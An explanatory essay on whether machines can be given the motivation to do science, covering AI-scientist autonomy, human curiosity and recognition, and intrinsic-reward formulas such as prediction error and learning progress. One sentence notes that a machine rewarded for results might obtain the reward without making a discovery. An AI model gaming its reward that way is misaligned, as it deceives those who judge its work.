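# Can an artificial agent be given the motivation to pursue scientific discovery?

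## What would it mean for a machine to be motivated to do science?

An artificial scientist is a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its beliefs with little or no human direction. Researchers have worked towards one since the 1960s, when the Stanford project DENDRAL began to infer the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the work from DENDRAL to Adam, his own laboratory robot that studied yeast genes, and on to today's language-model systems, which read papers, write code and draft results. He counts Adam as the first machine to make new discoveries by running its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. A person picked the subject for nearly all of these systems, whereas a machine motivated to do science would pick a subject itself and keep working on it.

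### Fitting the planets and asking about them

An example from planetary motion shows the difference. BACON, a program that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues developed, looked for equations that fit columns of numbers. As King describes it, the program's rules of thumb were to look for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Suppose someone gives a program of this kind each planet's average distance from the Sun, *a*, in units of the Earth's distance, and the time it takes to orbit the Sun, *P*, in years.

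| Planet | *a* | *P* | *P*/*a* | *P*/*a*² | product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.62 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

*P*/*a* grows with distance from the Sun and *P*/*a*² shrinks, so the program tries multiplying them. The result, *P*²/*a*³, is the same for every planet. The program has found Kepler's third law with a few lines of arithmetic.

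But a person had already decided to put the planets in one table and leave out the Moon, to record distance and period but not colour, and to measure distance from the Sun. Someone had also decided that the subject was worth studying.

A second program might have a telescope and no instructions. It sees a few points of light move against the background of stars. It cannot predict where they will be next month, and it gives up other uses of the telescope to keep watching them. It may never discover Kepler's law, but it has chosen what to study, which the first program left to a person.

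The second program is an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. A goal here is the state of affairs that the agent's actions tend to bring about. Engineers often produce agents by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to act in ways that bring more reward. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Engineers decide what earns reward, but the trained agent may pursue a different goal.

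Many agents also contain a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will respond to the agent's actions. The telescope program's world model would predict what will appear if the telescope points at a given patch of sky tomorrow. A law of nature here means a short general statement that explains many observations and holds in cases that nobody has yet observed. Unlike a table of past positions, Kepler's laws of planetary motion fit this definition, since they hold for Uranus, which astronomers found more than a century after his death.

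### Three meanings of "motivated"

People can call a machine motivated to do science when it carries out an assigned research task, when engineers have trained it with a reward for research, or when it chooses to do research without being asked. A machine can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A machine can look very independent while doing assigned research. In what King calls a self-driving laboratory, software picks the next experiment, robots carry it out, the result updates a model, and the cycle repeats. King grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5, and a closed loop like this, working on a question that people have fixed, is at level 3. Only a level 5 system identifies important problems itself. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides autonomy into four questions: who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles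 the physical work and recovery from mishaps, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A machine can take over the last three roles while people still choose the objective, so a laboratory that runs unattended for a month is very little evidence that the machine is motivated to do science.

Training by reward is one cause of how an agent behaves. Engineers might reward an agent for a proof that passes verification, an experiment that works, or an improvement in its own predictions. An agent trained this way may work hard on any problem it is given and otherwise do nothing.

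The term "unprompted research", by contrast, describes behaviour without specifying its cause. A reward could have produced the behaviour, as could imitation of what scientists write or a rule that a programmer wrote. This is the behaviour that needs explaining, and reward is of interest here as one way engineers might produce it.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came close to testing directly for this motivation. He gave each of six leading language models of 2025 a memory store, a way to message an operator, and a prompt saying that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles a run. In seven of the 18 runs the model set itself a project, in four it experimented on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. One run of OpenAI's o3 started from ant colonies and proposed a route-finding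 algorithm in which the ants also lay down a repelling scent. It then worked out when the algorithm would be stable, wrote a simulation that it had no means of running, and found four bugs by going through the code step by step.

This looks like unprompted research, but the prompt also described the agent as made for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

That is a kind of request. The models also had no instruments and could not run code, so nothing in the outside world could prove them wrong. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture.

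In one run of the same experiment, Gemini produced text that defined curiosity as an inner drive to reduce uncertainty and reported a "sense of accomplishment". Language models learn from human writing, where people often say such things, so the words are poor evidence of feeling. Szeider does not claim that the models are conscious. Whether a machine feels anything remains open, but the question of scientific motivation does not depend on the answer. It concerns what a machine does when nobody directs it, what it gives up to continue, and what in its construction or training makes it behave that way.

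### What an artificial scientist needs

A drive to investigate would be of little use to a machine that could not reason about what it found. In *The Artificial Scientist*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) tried to list everything an artificial scientist would need. They began from the Artificial Scientist Test, which counts a machine as generally intelligent once it independently produces research good enough for a Nobel prize. Drawing on the Royal Society's motto, *nullius in verba* ("take nobody's word for it"), they hold that a scientist establishes truth by experiment rather than by relying on testimony, and they derive seven requirements from this.

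- The agent can represent hypotheses, meaning statements that are either true or false.
- It can reason by induction, from observations to general statements, since an agent that takes nobody's word has only observations to start from.
- It can reason by deduction, which draws out what already follows from its knowledge, and by abduction, which proposes what might be true. Testable hypotheses come from abduction.
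- It can tell causes from effects, and can explain its results in terms that its audience understands and values.
- It can evaluate hypotheses before testing them, by how plausible they are and by what an answer would be worth.
- It can design experiments that isolate a suspected cause, and can plan a series of them with an eye to cost, information and risk.
- It can act on the world, and so go and get the observation it needs instead of waiting for it to turn up.

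Each experiment changes the resources left for the next, so Bennett and Maruyama suggest that an agent might do better to judge a plan by the geometric mean of its possible outcomes than by the arithmetic mean. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to double a laboratory's resources or to destroy nine tenths of them. The arithmetic mean of the two outcomes is (2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05, a small gain. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.1), about 0.45, and a laboratory that kept taking this gamble would almost certainly lose nearly all its resources.

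The list does not include motivation under that name. Bennett (2025) does name it in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writing that an artificial scientist needs "autonomy, agency, motives" and the ability to balance exploring for knowledge against acting to profit from it. The earlier paper's discussion of evaluating hypotheses shows more clearly why.

### Hume's point

Any set of observations fits a great many hypotheses. Thinking takes time and computing power, so an agent cannot consider them all and has to choose. Bennett and Maruyama apply Hume's guillotine, David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. An agent could hold every recorded fact about the sky and still have no reason to study Mars tonight rather than some faint star, because choosing what to test next requires a judgment about what it ought to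 do. They conclude that designers must give the agent an ought by which to judge hypotheses.

The standard they propose has two parts, plausibility and worth. The agent should start with the most plausible explanation, meaning the one most likely to be true. Worth, which they call potential profit, is what anyone would gain by proving or disproving an explanation. Plausibility alone is not enough. For example, the number of pebbles on a certain beach is odd or even. Both hypotheses are plausible, and a robot could find the answer by counting, but hardly anyone would call the count a contribution to science.

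An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* argues that science supplies a natural objective for an AI system. On this view, the fundamental goal of science is to build models that predict what will happen, so the system should predict the results of experiments as well as it can. This objective provides a good way to compare two theories of the planets, but no reason to study planets rather than tides or pebbles. Somebody also had to choose that the system ought to predict as well as it can.

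The argument from Hume requires only that the agent have some standard at the start. Designers could supply a very general standard and leave the agent to apply it, so a person would not have to choose each question. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) describes "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and learn to achieve them, as a natural framework for machines that decide what to investigate. Their designers still had to decide how such an agent picks its goals, but human scientists did not invent their first motives either.

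The general standard is harder to write down. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) observes that nobody can simply tell an AI to "do science", because the machine needs some way to detect its own progress. Bennett and Maruyama also have doubts about how much a reward function can specify.

People also disagree about whose standard it should be. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI understands human values perfectly, and argues that it still should not choose our research questions. On this view, communities work out their values by deliberating rather than discovering them as fixed facts, so a machine that skipped to the right answer would bypass the process that gives the answer its authority. This argument is about who has the right to choose and does not show that a machine could not choose. The paper leaves aside whether AI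 systems might one day have ends of their own.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, identify much the same gap using the history of science. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist specifies a function to optimise by defining its inputs, its outputs and how to score the outputs. Their leading example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and is scored on how far the predicted parts lie from their true positions. The problem is "easy" in the sense that its form is clear from the outset, though the engineering can be extremely difficult.

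The hard problem is deciding which problem to solve. Battleday and Gershman divide it into domain specification (choosing which phenomena the theory should explain) and constraint specification (determining what any acceptable theory must respect, given what we already know). Once a scientist has settled both, only the easy problem of searching for the best theory remains. Scientists usually go through this process more than once, revising the domain when a theory turns out to contradict itself or to cover more than anyone expected.

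AlphaFold2 depended on a human step of this kind. Biologists had wanted to know each movement a chain of amino acids makes as it folds. The program's designers tried to predict only the final shape, and this narrower question let them use a large amount of sequence data that had little bearing on the folding process.

Programs that rediscover old laws show the same pattern. AI Feynman recovers formulas from tables of physical data. For Newton's law of gravitation, its table holds the force, the masses and positions of two bodies, and the gravitational constant. Newton had no such table and had to suppose that there was a constant, that only masses and positions mattered, and that a force could act across empty space. STAHLp, a program from the 1980s, "discovers" oxygen when it resolves a contradiction between two statements about mercury and its ore-like oxide. In Lavoisier's day, most chemists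 on the European continent did not think air entered into chemical combinations. Lavoisier had to bring air into chemistry and start measuring it before he could explain why metals gain weight on heating.

Tests for artificial scientists can contain the same hidden help. In *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, Yin (2024) proposes seven tests for an agent working without human-generated knowledge. One is to infer the Sun-centred model from observations of the sky. A machine that passed would have gone well beyond BACON, but the examiner would still have chosen what it studied.

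AI systems have improved greatly since Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024, but the division of labour between humans and AI has changed less. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) notes that benchmarks, training objectives and deployment still reward answers to questions posed by someone else, and King finds that current systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

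Engineers could reasonably try to reduce the hard problem to the easy one by writing a function that scores research questions and letting the machine optimise it, so that the machine finds its own problems. A reward for curiosity is one attempt at this. But someone must first decide what makes a question score well, which is Hume's difficulty again. Battleday and Gershman accept this when they write that building an AI scientist means shaping its tastes and preferences as well as its problem-solving ability. Their example to follow is the good graduate adviser, who teaches students which problems matter, which phenomena are interesting and which explanations count.

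## What drives human scientists, and why is it hard to copy?

A graduate adviser can shape a student's taste in problems because the student already wants to find things out. Engineers building an artificial scientist have to supply that desire themselves, so it helps to know what it consists of in people. Psychologists have studied it as a group of emotions that includes curiosity, interest and wonder. Sociologists and philosophers of science have focused more on what scientists want from one another, above all recognition for being first to make a discovery.

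### Curiosity as a gap in knowledge

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation. A person notices a gap in what they know, and the gap bothers them somewhat as hunger does until they find the answer. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, why it fades quickly, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why the answer often disappoints. Earlier theories had passed over these features.

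People can notice a gap only if they already know something about the subject. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) explains that, on this theory, curiosity is strongest when the gap is moderate. Someone who has never heard that the planets move doesn't wonder about their orbits. Someone who has just learned Kepler's third law may badly want to know why a planet's orbital period is linked to its distance from the Sun. A physicist who can derive the law from Newton's theory of gravitation no longer wonders why.

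This explains why someone works on a crossword clue better than it explains a scientific career, because the feeling ends with the answer and a scientist may work on one subject for forty years. In *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, Golman and Loewenstein propose a broader underlying motive, a universal desire to know for its own sake and to make sense of the world. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) describes a model by Murayama and colleagues in which interesting knowledge acts as a reward, making the person more likely to seek knowledge again. What they have learned also gives them new questions to ask.

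A more serious problem for the gap theory is that people ignore nearly all the gaps in their knowledge, so noticing a gap can't be enough to make them curious. Erdemli and colleagues propose that people first appraise a gap automatically, and become curious if the missing knowledge seems new, relevant to something they care about, and within their power to cope with. For example, someone who suspects their spouse of an affair may want to know the truth if they could then leave or repair the marriage. If they can't afford a divorce, they may dread the same information and avoid it.

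### Interest, wonder and surprise

The psychologist Paul Silvia complained in his review *Interest* (2008) that his field had overlooked the subject. He found that a similar pair of judgments predicts what people find interesting. *Knowledge Emotions*, a Noba textbook chapter, explains that people find something interesting when it is new or complex and they feel able to understand it. If it is new and they feel unable to understand it, they are confused instead. In one test, film scholars found clips submitted to a local festival more interesting and less confusing than ordinary viewers did. Experts in the arts responded similarly to experimental visual art.

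Training changes what a person finds interesting. To copy this kind of interest, an artificial agent would need both a measure of novelty and an estimate of what it could come to understand. That estimate would have to change as the agent improved.

Scientists' other emotions are harder to study because they rarely appear in papers and textbooks, as *Scientific Experiments beyond Surprise and Beauty* points out, so researchers have asked scientists directly. For *Beauty in Experiment*, Ivanova, Ritz and colleagues drew on long interviews with 215 scientists in four countries about the beauty they find in experimental work, which philosophers had mostly studied through historical cases. Milena Ivanova and Brandon Vaidyanathan also studied surprise in science and, according to Krenn and Champion (2026) in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, found that it often includes a feeling of beauty or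 elegance when a new insight fits together unexpectedly well. Interviews can show that scientists have and value these experiences, but not that scientists who lack them would discover less.

An event can be improbable without being surprising in this sense. *What Makes Something Surprising?* gives the example of its own abstract, which has exactly 190 words. Readers had no reason to expect that number, but it doesn't surprise them.

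Awe, or wonder, comes from meeting something so far outside a person's experience that they have to change their beliefs to accommodate it. The philosopher Helen De Cruz argued in *Wonderstruck* (2024) that wonder makes familiar things look strange and so helps people escape their usual patterns of thought. Krenn and Champion take up her argument because it suggests a use for wonder in scientific revolutions. An astronomer can be curious about Mercury's next position without changing their picture of the heavens, but wonder might lead them to doubt it.

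### What scientists in industry say

None of this shows how much each motive matters to people who do research for a living. Sauermann and Cohen looked for evidence in companies, where economists had paid more attention to profit as a motive for innovation than to what employees wanted. *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010) uses data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with doctorates. Their working paper from two years earlier used a larger sample of over 11,000 industrial scientists and engineers from a 2003 American survey.

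The survey asked people how important eight job benefits were to them: salary, fringe benefits, security, promotion prospects, responsibility, independence, intellectual challenge and the chance to contribute to society. Sauermann and Cohen compared the answers with the number of patent applications each person had. Those who rated challenge, independence and income highly had the most, according to R&D World's *Want Innovation?*. People who cared about job security had fewer than expected, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Motivated to innovate*.

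Longer hours did not account for the advantage of people who valued challenge or independence, although keen people do work longer and output rose with hours up to about 60 a week. In the working paper, those who rated challenge as very important had more patent applications per hour worked. Cohen concluded that motives affect the character of a person's effort more than its quantity. Sauermann suggested that people who want a challenge may choose more promising projects. If so, motivation would help solve what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem of deciding what to work on.

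That suggestion is a conjecture, because the results are correlations and the influence could run the other way. A company may give its most inventive work to people who ask for challenging jobs, or people may come to value challenge after inventing something. Patent applications are also only a proxy for discovery, which nobody can measure directly, and many discoveries about nature never lead to a patent. Still, income appears in the results alongside challenge and independence, so it is hard to believe that productive scientists care only about knowledge.

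### The priority rule

The survey's eight benefits did not include recognition by other scientists, which is one of the main rewards in academic science. Under the priority rule, scientists credit a discovery to whoever makes it first. Anyone who makes it later receives little or no credit, even if they worked independently and were only a few weeks behind.

The sociologist Robert Merton examined the rule in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He began with the long history of quarrels over who was first, such as the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. He attributed these quarrels to science as an institution, which prizes originality above almost everything else. He thought vanity was a poor explanation, because modest people fought these battles too, as did friends and compatriots who stood to gain nothing. A scientist cannot own a law of nature or charge others for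 using it. Once the law is public, the discoverer keeps only the recognition for finding it, sometimes in the form of a name, as in Kepler's laws.

The rule also gives people a reason to publish. Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for about twenty years without publishing the theory when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 containing much the same idea. Within weeks, Darwin's friends arranged for papers by both men to be presented to the Linnean Society, and *On the Origin of Species* appeared the following year. Curiosity had kept Darwin working on the theory, but he didn't publish it until he was at risk of losing priority.

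The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule also helps divide scientists sensibly among lines of research. His argument depends on society gaining most of the benefit of a discovery the first time someone makes it.

For example, suppose laboratory A has a 60% chance of making a certain discovery and laboratory B, using a different method, has a 30% chance. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72. B adds only 0.12 to A's 0.60, and A adds 0.42 to B's 0.30. Now suppose that the prize for a discovery is worth 1, and that if both succeed, which happens 18% of the time, each is equally likely to have been first.

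| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory adds to the chance of a discovery | 0.42 | 0.12 | |
| Expected prize if every success earns one | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Expected prize if only the first success earns one | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Rewarding only the first laboratory to succeed brings each laboratory's expected prize closer to what it adds to society's chance of getting the discovery, and the expected prizes now sum to that chance. The weaker method attracts fewer people than it would if every success earned a prize, though it still attracts some. Crowding also helps, because when dozens of groups are pursuing the best method, a newcomer has so little chance of being first that a neglected method may offer better odds. Scientists who care only about credit can therefore end up spread across several approaches, as a planner would want.

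The rule leads scientists to hide their work from rivals and rush to publish, and it gives them little reason to repeat someone else's experiment. Strevens's starting assumption is also weaker when a result is doubtful, because a second team that independently gets the same answer provides a useful check.

The desire for fame can also lead people to do useful science, so an artificial scientist might contribute without any love of truth if something else pushed it towards discoveries. But recognition works as a motive because other scientists check claims and decide whether they matter. An ambitious scientist has to guess what these judges will value, and the judges rely on their own sense of what is interesting. Engineers could reward a machine for results in a similar way, but someone would have to judge the results, and the machine might find ways to get the reward without making a discovery.

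### Competition, culture and a finite life

Krenn, a physicist whose programs design quantum experiments, and Champion, a philosopher, ask which of scientists' motives could be recreated artificially. In their account, curiosity makes a scientist explore, interest gives the exploration a direction, and surprise and wonder keep attention on the unexpected. They add the influence of competition, the culture around scientists, and the knowledge that they will die. They raise these as research questions and do not claim to have recreated any of these motives or influences.

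Competition looks like the easiest motive to supply. Engineers could run two research agents on the same problem and reward only the one that finishes first. This would copy the form of the priority rule, and the agents might well learn to work faster. But Krenn and Champion ask for "true competitive behavior", and a race alone would reproduce little of what human competition involves. Human rivals also want the esteem of people whose opinion they respect, and they can see a rival's success as a reason to learn from the rival or move to a different problem.

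Krenn and Champion write that wonder is intertwined with cultural practices, and they ask what kind of AI "culture" might give rise to something similar. A group of agents could exchange results, criticise them and build a shared record of what they admire. But if nothing outside the group corrected them, they might come to admire work that is useless to anyone else.

Krenn and Champion's most unusual suggestion is to give machines an artificially finite life, because scientists may work harder knowing their time is short. A time limit would force an agent to set priorities, but it could also discourage exploration. For example, a laboratory's usual method might produce one result a day, while trying a new method takes a day and produces none. There is a 10% chance that the new method then yields three results a day; otherwise, the laboratory returns to the old one. With *T* days left, the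 old method gives *T* results, and trying the new one gives an average of (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1)(*T* − 1) = 1.2(*T* − 1). The trial increases the expected number of results only if more than six days remain, so an agent with five days left would do better on average by keeping the old method.

People who think about death may be motivated by the hope of leaving work that outlasts them. That hope requires caring about what happens after one is gone, and a deadline does not create that concern.

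### Mixed motives

Scientists' motivation may be hard to copy, partly because they don't all share a single motive. Sauermann and Cohen found that the desires for challenge, independence and income were all associated with inventiveness. People also differ greatly in curiosity, which is part of a broader personality trait, openness to experience, that also predicts how often a person feels awe. An engineer would therefore have to choose which scientist's motivation to copy.

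But a machine would need only one mixture that works, and it need not be anyone's in particular. Engineers already combine motives in reinforcement learning. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe the usual method, in which an agent receives an extrinsic reward for success at an outside task and an intrinsic reward for its own learning or surprise, and tries to maximise their sum. With a weight added, this is

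total reward = extrinsic reward + *β* × intrinsic reward,

where the designer picks *β* to set how much outside success the agent will give up in order to learn. Different values of *β*, or different intrinsic rewards, would give agents with different temperaments.

Variety in what scientists find interesting might be worth preserving, because it leads them to look in many places. A thousand copies of one agent would share the same taste and could all neglect the same thing. Krenn and Champion warn that hidden biases in a system's design or objectives can leave part of a subject unexplored even when it contains something interesting. Building many different agents would be a remedy, but it requires knowing which differences are useful, which no survey has yet established.

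### Years in a community

Scientists also acquire their motives slowly and from other people. The film scholars in Silvia's work found difficult clips interesting because of years of study, and a doctoral student learns in a similar way which results interest the rest of the laboratory. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, trace the start of this process to early childhood. Children at play learn that other people have different goals and that some of what they hear is false. Over many such encounters, they develop the scepticism they later use to decide which people and sources to trust. Stefik and Price want to build AI systems that develop in the same way. When they wrote, such systems could do no more than an infant.

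Language models offer a possible shortcut, because they learn from a large part of what scientific communities have written. They can pick up which topics drew attention, which arguments persuaded people and what reviewers complained about. They can learn less about motives, because papers leave them out. Emotions in science are hard to study for the same reason. A paper usually reports the experiment that worked and includes little about why its authors cared or which ideas they dropped early on. Stefik and Price add that models trained on web text learn it without its context, so they often cannot tell where a statement came from or whether to trust it.

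The length of training may matter less for machines than for people. Every student has to start from the beginning, but engineers can copy a trained system as often as they like, so a long education would need to succeed only once. The community's response is the hard part to replace. When a student proposes a project and an adviser winces, the student adjusts. A machine could learn from the same kind of correction if experienced scientists were willing to give enough of it.

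### Emotions and bodies

On many accounts, curiosity is an emotion, and human emotions involve the body. Erdemli and colleagues say an emotional response includes changes in heart rate, perspiration and pupil size, as well as a conscious feeling and an urge to act. Krenn and Champion observe that emotions so far exist only in biological systems. They leave open whether a computer could reproduce what emotions do for a scientist or whether some form of biological body is necessary.

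The best reply is that a machine may need only the function of an emotion, not the feeling. According to Noba's chapter, surprise makes a person stop, attend to the unexpected thing and work out whether it is dangerous. A program can likewise interrupt its task to investigate a failed prediction, without a racing heart. Interest counteracts anxiety, which would otherwise lead people to avoid unfamiliar things and never learn about them. A machine that feels no anxiety may still avoid the unfamiliar if familiar actions have always brought it reward, so it could also need a counterweight, though this could be a number rather than a feeling.

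Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that curiosity enables organisms to make discoveries that solve problems whose rewards either mislead the learner or come too rarely to guide learning. Artificial learning agents face the same problem. Krenn and Champion point to agents that learned to play many computer games without using the games' scores. Their designers rewarded them for taking actions whose results they could not yet predict, which led them to explore even if they felt no curiosity.

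Brain research gives this reply some support. *The Neural Markers of Perceptual Uncertainty/Curiosity* recounts a 2009 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that curiosity is associated with activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain structure that is also active when people expect other kinds of reward. Lange and Kording conclude from several reviews that humans and other animals process intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in similar ways, or at least through highly overlapping circuits. Many species, including humans, will also give up part of an uncertain reward to learn sooner how likely they are to get it, even when they can't use the information. One explanation, discussed in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, is the "common currency" hypothesis that information has value in itself because the brain processes it with the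 machinery it uses for reward.

The overlap is only partial. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* (2022) separated the two statistically in a brain-imaging experiment. One region towards the front of the brain tracked the value of information, another tracked the value of reward, and the two signals combined in the striatum, a deeper structure that includes the caudate nucleus. This complicates the idea of a single currency, but it doesn't support the view that curiosity must be beyond a machine, since two separate values that combine before a choice look much like the sum that engineers already use.

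The brain studies do not show what makes a question worth asking. The answer to a quiz question and a new law of nature might both excite the caudate nucleus, but a scan would not explain why someone would work on one of them for twenty years. Engineers need to know an emotion's function in detail before they can copy it. Curiosity, for example, also improves memory, even for unrelated things a person comes across while curious. Krenn and Champion accept that the usual computable measures of surprise miss the emotion that psychologists describe. Krenn's own project has collected more than four thousand ratings of research ideas but has not explained what makes an idea interesting.

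### Goals that change with the scientist

"Understand gravity" is a strange goal to give a machine. Lange and Kording note that human goals are usually abstract. A hungry person wants to eat, and it hardly matters what or where. Goals also change with circumstances. If a cyclist gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend, their goal for the next half hour is to fix the bicycle. Understanding gravity is also an abstract goal, but nobody can tell when they have achieved it the way a hungry person can tell when they have eaten enough.

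What scientists want to understand also changes as they learn. For an astronomer in 1680, understanding gravity could have meant explaining why planets obey Kepler's laws. Newton did that in 1687 and left his successors wondering how a force could act across empty space. Einstein's theory of 1915 replaced the force with the curvature of space and time, and physicists have since tried to reconcile that theory with quantum mechanics. A reward fixed in 1680 for explaining Kepler's laws would have given an agent no reason to continue after Newton explained them.

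A fixed rule can still produce changing goals, just as hunger leads people to seek different foods. If a machine's reward depended on how much it was learning, a subject would stop being rewarding once the machine had mastered it, and the machine would move on to another. Lange and Kording cite evidence that people work somewhat like this, and are motivated more by how fast their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself. Agents can also build new goals out of old ones. A child who finds that a red button turns on a red light may wonder whether a green button turns the light green, and Lange and Kording describe an artificial agent that explored effectively by combining ideas in a similar, language-like way. But the child already has the words "green" and "button", whereas physicists had to construct the idea of curved spacetime before anyone could make it a goal.

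A test for understanding itself would help. Krenn and Champion start from one by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Someone who understands Newton's theory can see at once that a planet would need to move faster to keep the same orbit around a heavier Sun. The test does not mention feelings or brains, so in principle it could apply to a machine, but it is hard to say what "without exact calculation" means for a computer program. Krenn and Champion therefore changed it into a test of teaching, related to the Turing test, in which the machine has to pass its understanding on. They acknowledge that this test cannot be run on a large scale. Training an agent, however, requires rewards for a very large number of attempts.

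## Can curiosity be written as a reward?

After every action, a program can compute an intrinsic reward from the agent's own predictions, so nobody has to judge whether the agent has understood anything. Since 1990, engineers have tried four main versions, which reward the agent for making wrong predictions, improving its predictions, finding shorter descriptions of what it has seen, or changing its beliefs.

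An example with three coins shows how these rewards differ. Suppose an agent can toss any of the coins as often as it likes and has nothing else to do. It knows that coin A is fair, that coin B lands on one side 90% of the time, and that coin C has heads on both sides. It doesn't know which side B favours, and heads and tails are equally likely. A curious person would toss B a few times, find out which side it favours, and then look for something else to do.

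### Prediction error

The oldest of these rewards is surprise. The agent's world model gives each possible outcome a probability before the agent acts, and the reward afterwards is

surprise = −log₂ *p*(what happened),

measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits, and a certain outcome earns nothing. Many programs use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation instead, which has much the same effect.

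An agent rewarded for prediction error goes wherever its predictions are poor. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) dates the first such agents to his own work of 1990. He says they relied on an optimistic assumption, that a predictor would improve wherever its errors were large.

This assumption fails for the coins. Coin C gives no surprise. Coin A gives 1 bit per toss, and so does coin B at first, because an agent that doesn't know which side B favours gives heads a probability of 1/2. If B lands heads, the agent becomes 90% confident that it favours heads, and predicts heads with a probability of (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. The expected surprise of B's next toss falls to 0.68 bits, while A's stays at 1 bit. The agent therefore stops tossing B, which it is learning about, and tosses A, the fair coin, for ever.

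An agent rewarded for surprise can sit in front of a television that shows random pictures and keep collecting reward without learning anything, because it can never predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In a laboratory, a broken thermometer that gives random readings could have the same effect.

Surprise still turned out to be a useful reward in many computer games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two mazes. In most of these experiments, the only reward was the error in the agent's own predictions. The researchers also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal information about the score. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded for every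 moment it stays alive will score well. Without the signal, losing a life simply returned the agent to an opening screen it could already predict, so it earned little reward.

Predicting every pixel of the next frame worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors, so the agents predicted a shorter summary of the frame. In one version, a neural network with random, fixed weights produced the summary. In another, the network learned to keep whatever helped it infer the agent's last action from the frames before and after it.

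Agents using the learned summary scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using the random summary did so in 70%. An agent playing Super Mario Bros. reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. When both players in Pong were rewarded for surprise, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

Some curious agents did worse than random play, which is already a low standard. Burda and colleagues suggest that others succeeded partly because game designers guide players by showing them new things as they improve. In nature, the most surprising things are not necessarily the most instructive, so high scores in these games are weak evidence of how well the same agents would do at science.

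One of the mazes had nine rooms and a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents that also received a reward for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

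*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) recommends the learned summary as an easy workaround, because a summary that keeps only what the agent can control will leave out a television that changes by itself. But the agent in the maze held the remote control, and the television slowed its learning with either kind of summary. The learned summary would also be a poor workaround in astronomy, where it might leave out the planets because astronomers can't move them.

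### Learning progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a predictor's improvement instead of its errors. In a common version of the formula, the agent makes a prediction, sees the outcome, learns from it, and then checks how much better it would now have predicted the same outcome:

learning progress = log₂ *p*(outcome, after learning) − log₂ *p*(outcome, before learning).

The agent earns nothing from coin A, because it gives heads a probability of 1/2 before and after every toss. It earns nothing from coin C either. After the first toss of B, the agent raises the probability of the side it saw from 0.5 to 0.82, which earns it log₂(0.82/0.5), or about 0.71 bits. The second toss earns it about 0.36 bits on average, and the reward keeps shrinking as the agent becomes sure which side B favours. An agent with this reward does roughly what the curious person did.

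*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) takes up the same idea, citing a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues that found people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. But the 2025 paper still describes reliable exploration near a noisy television as an open problem, more than thirty years after Schmidhuber pointed out the difficulty.

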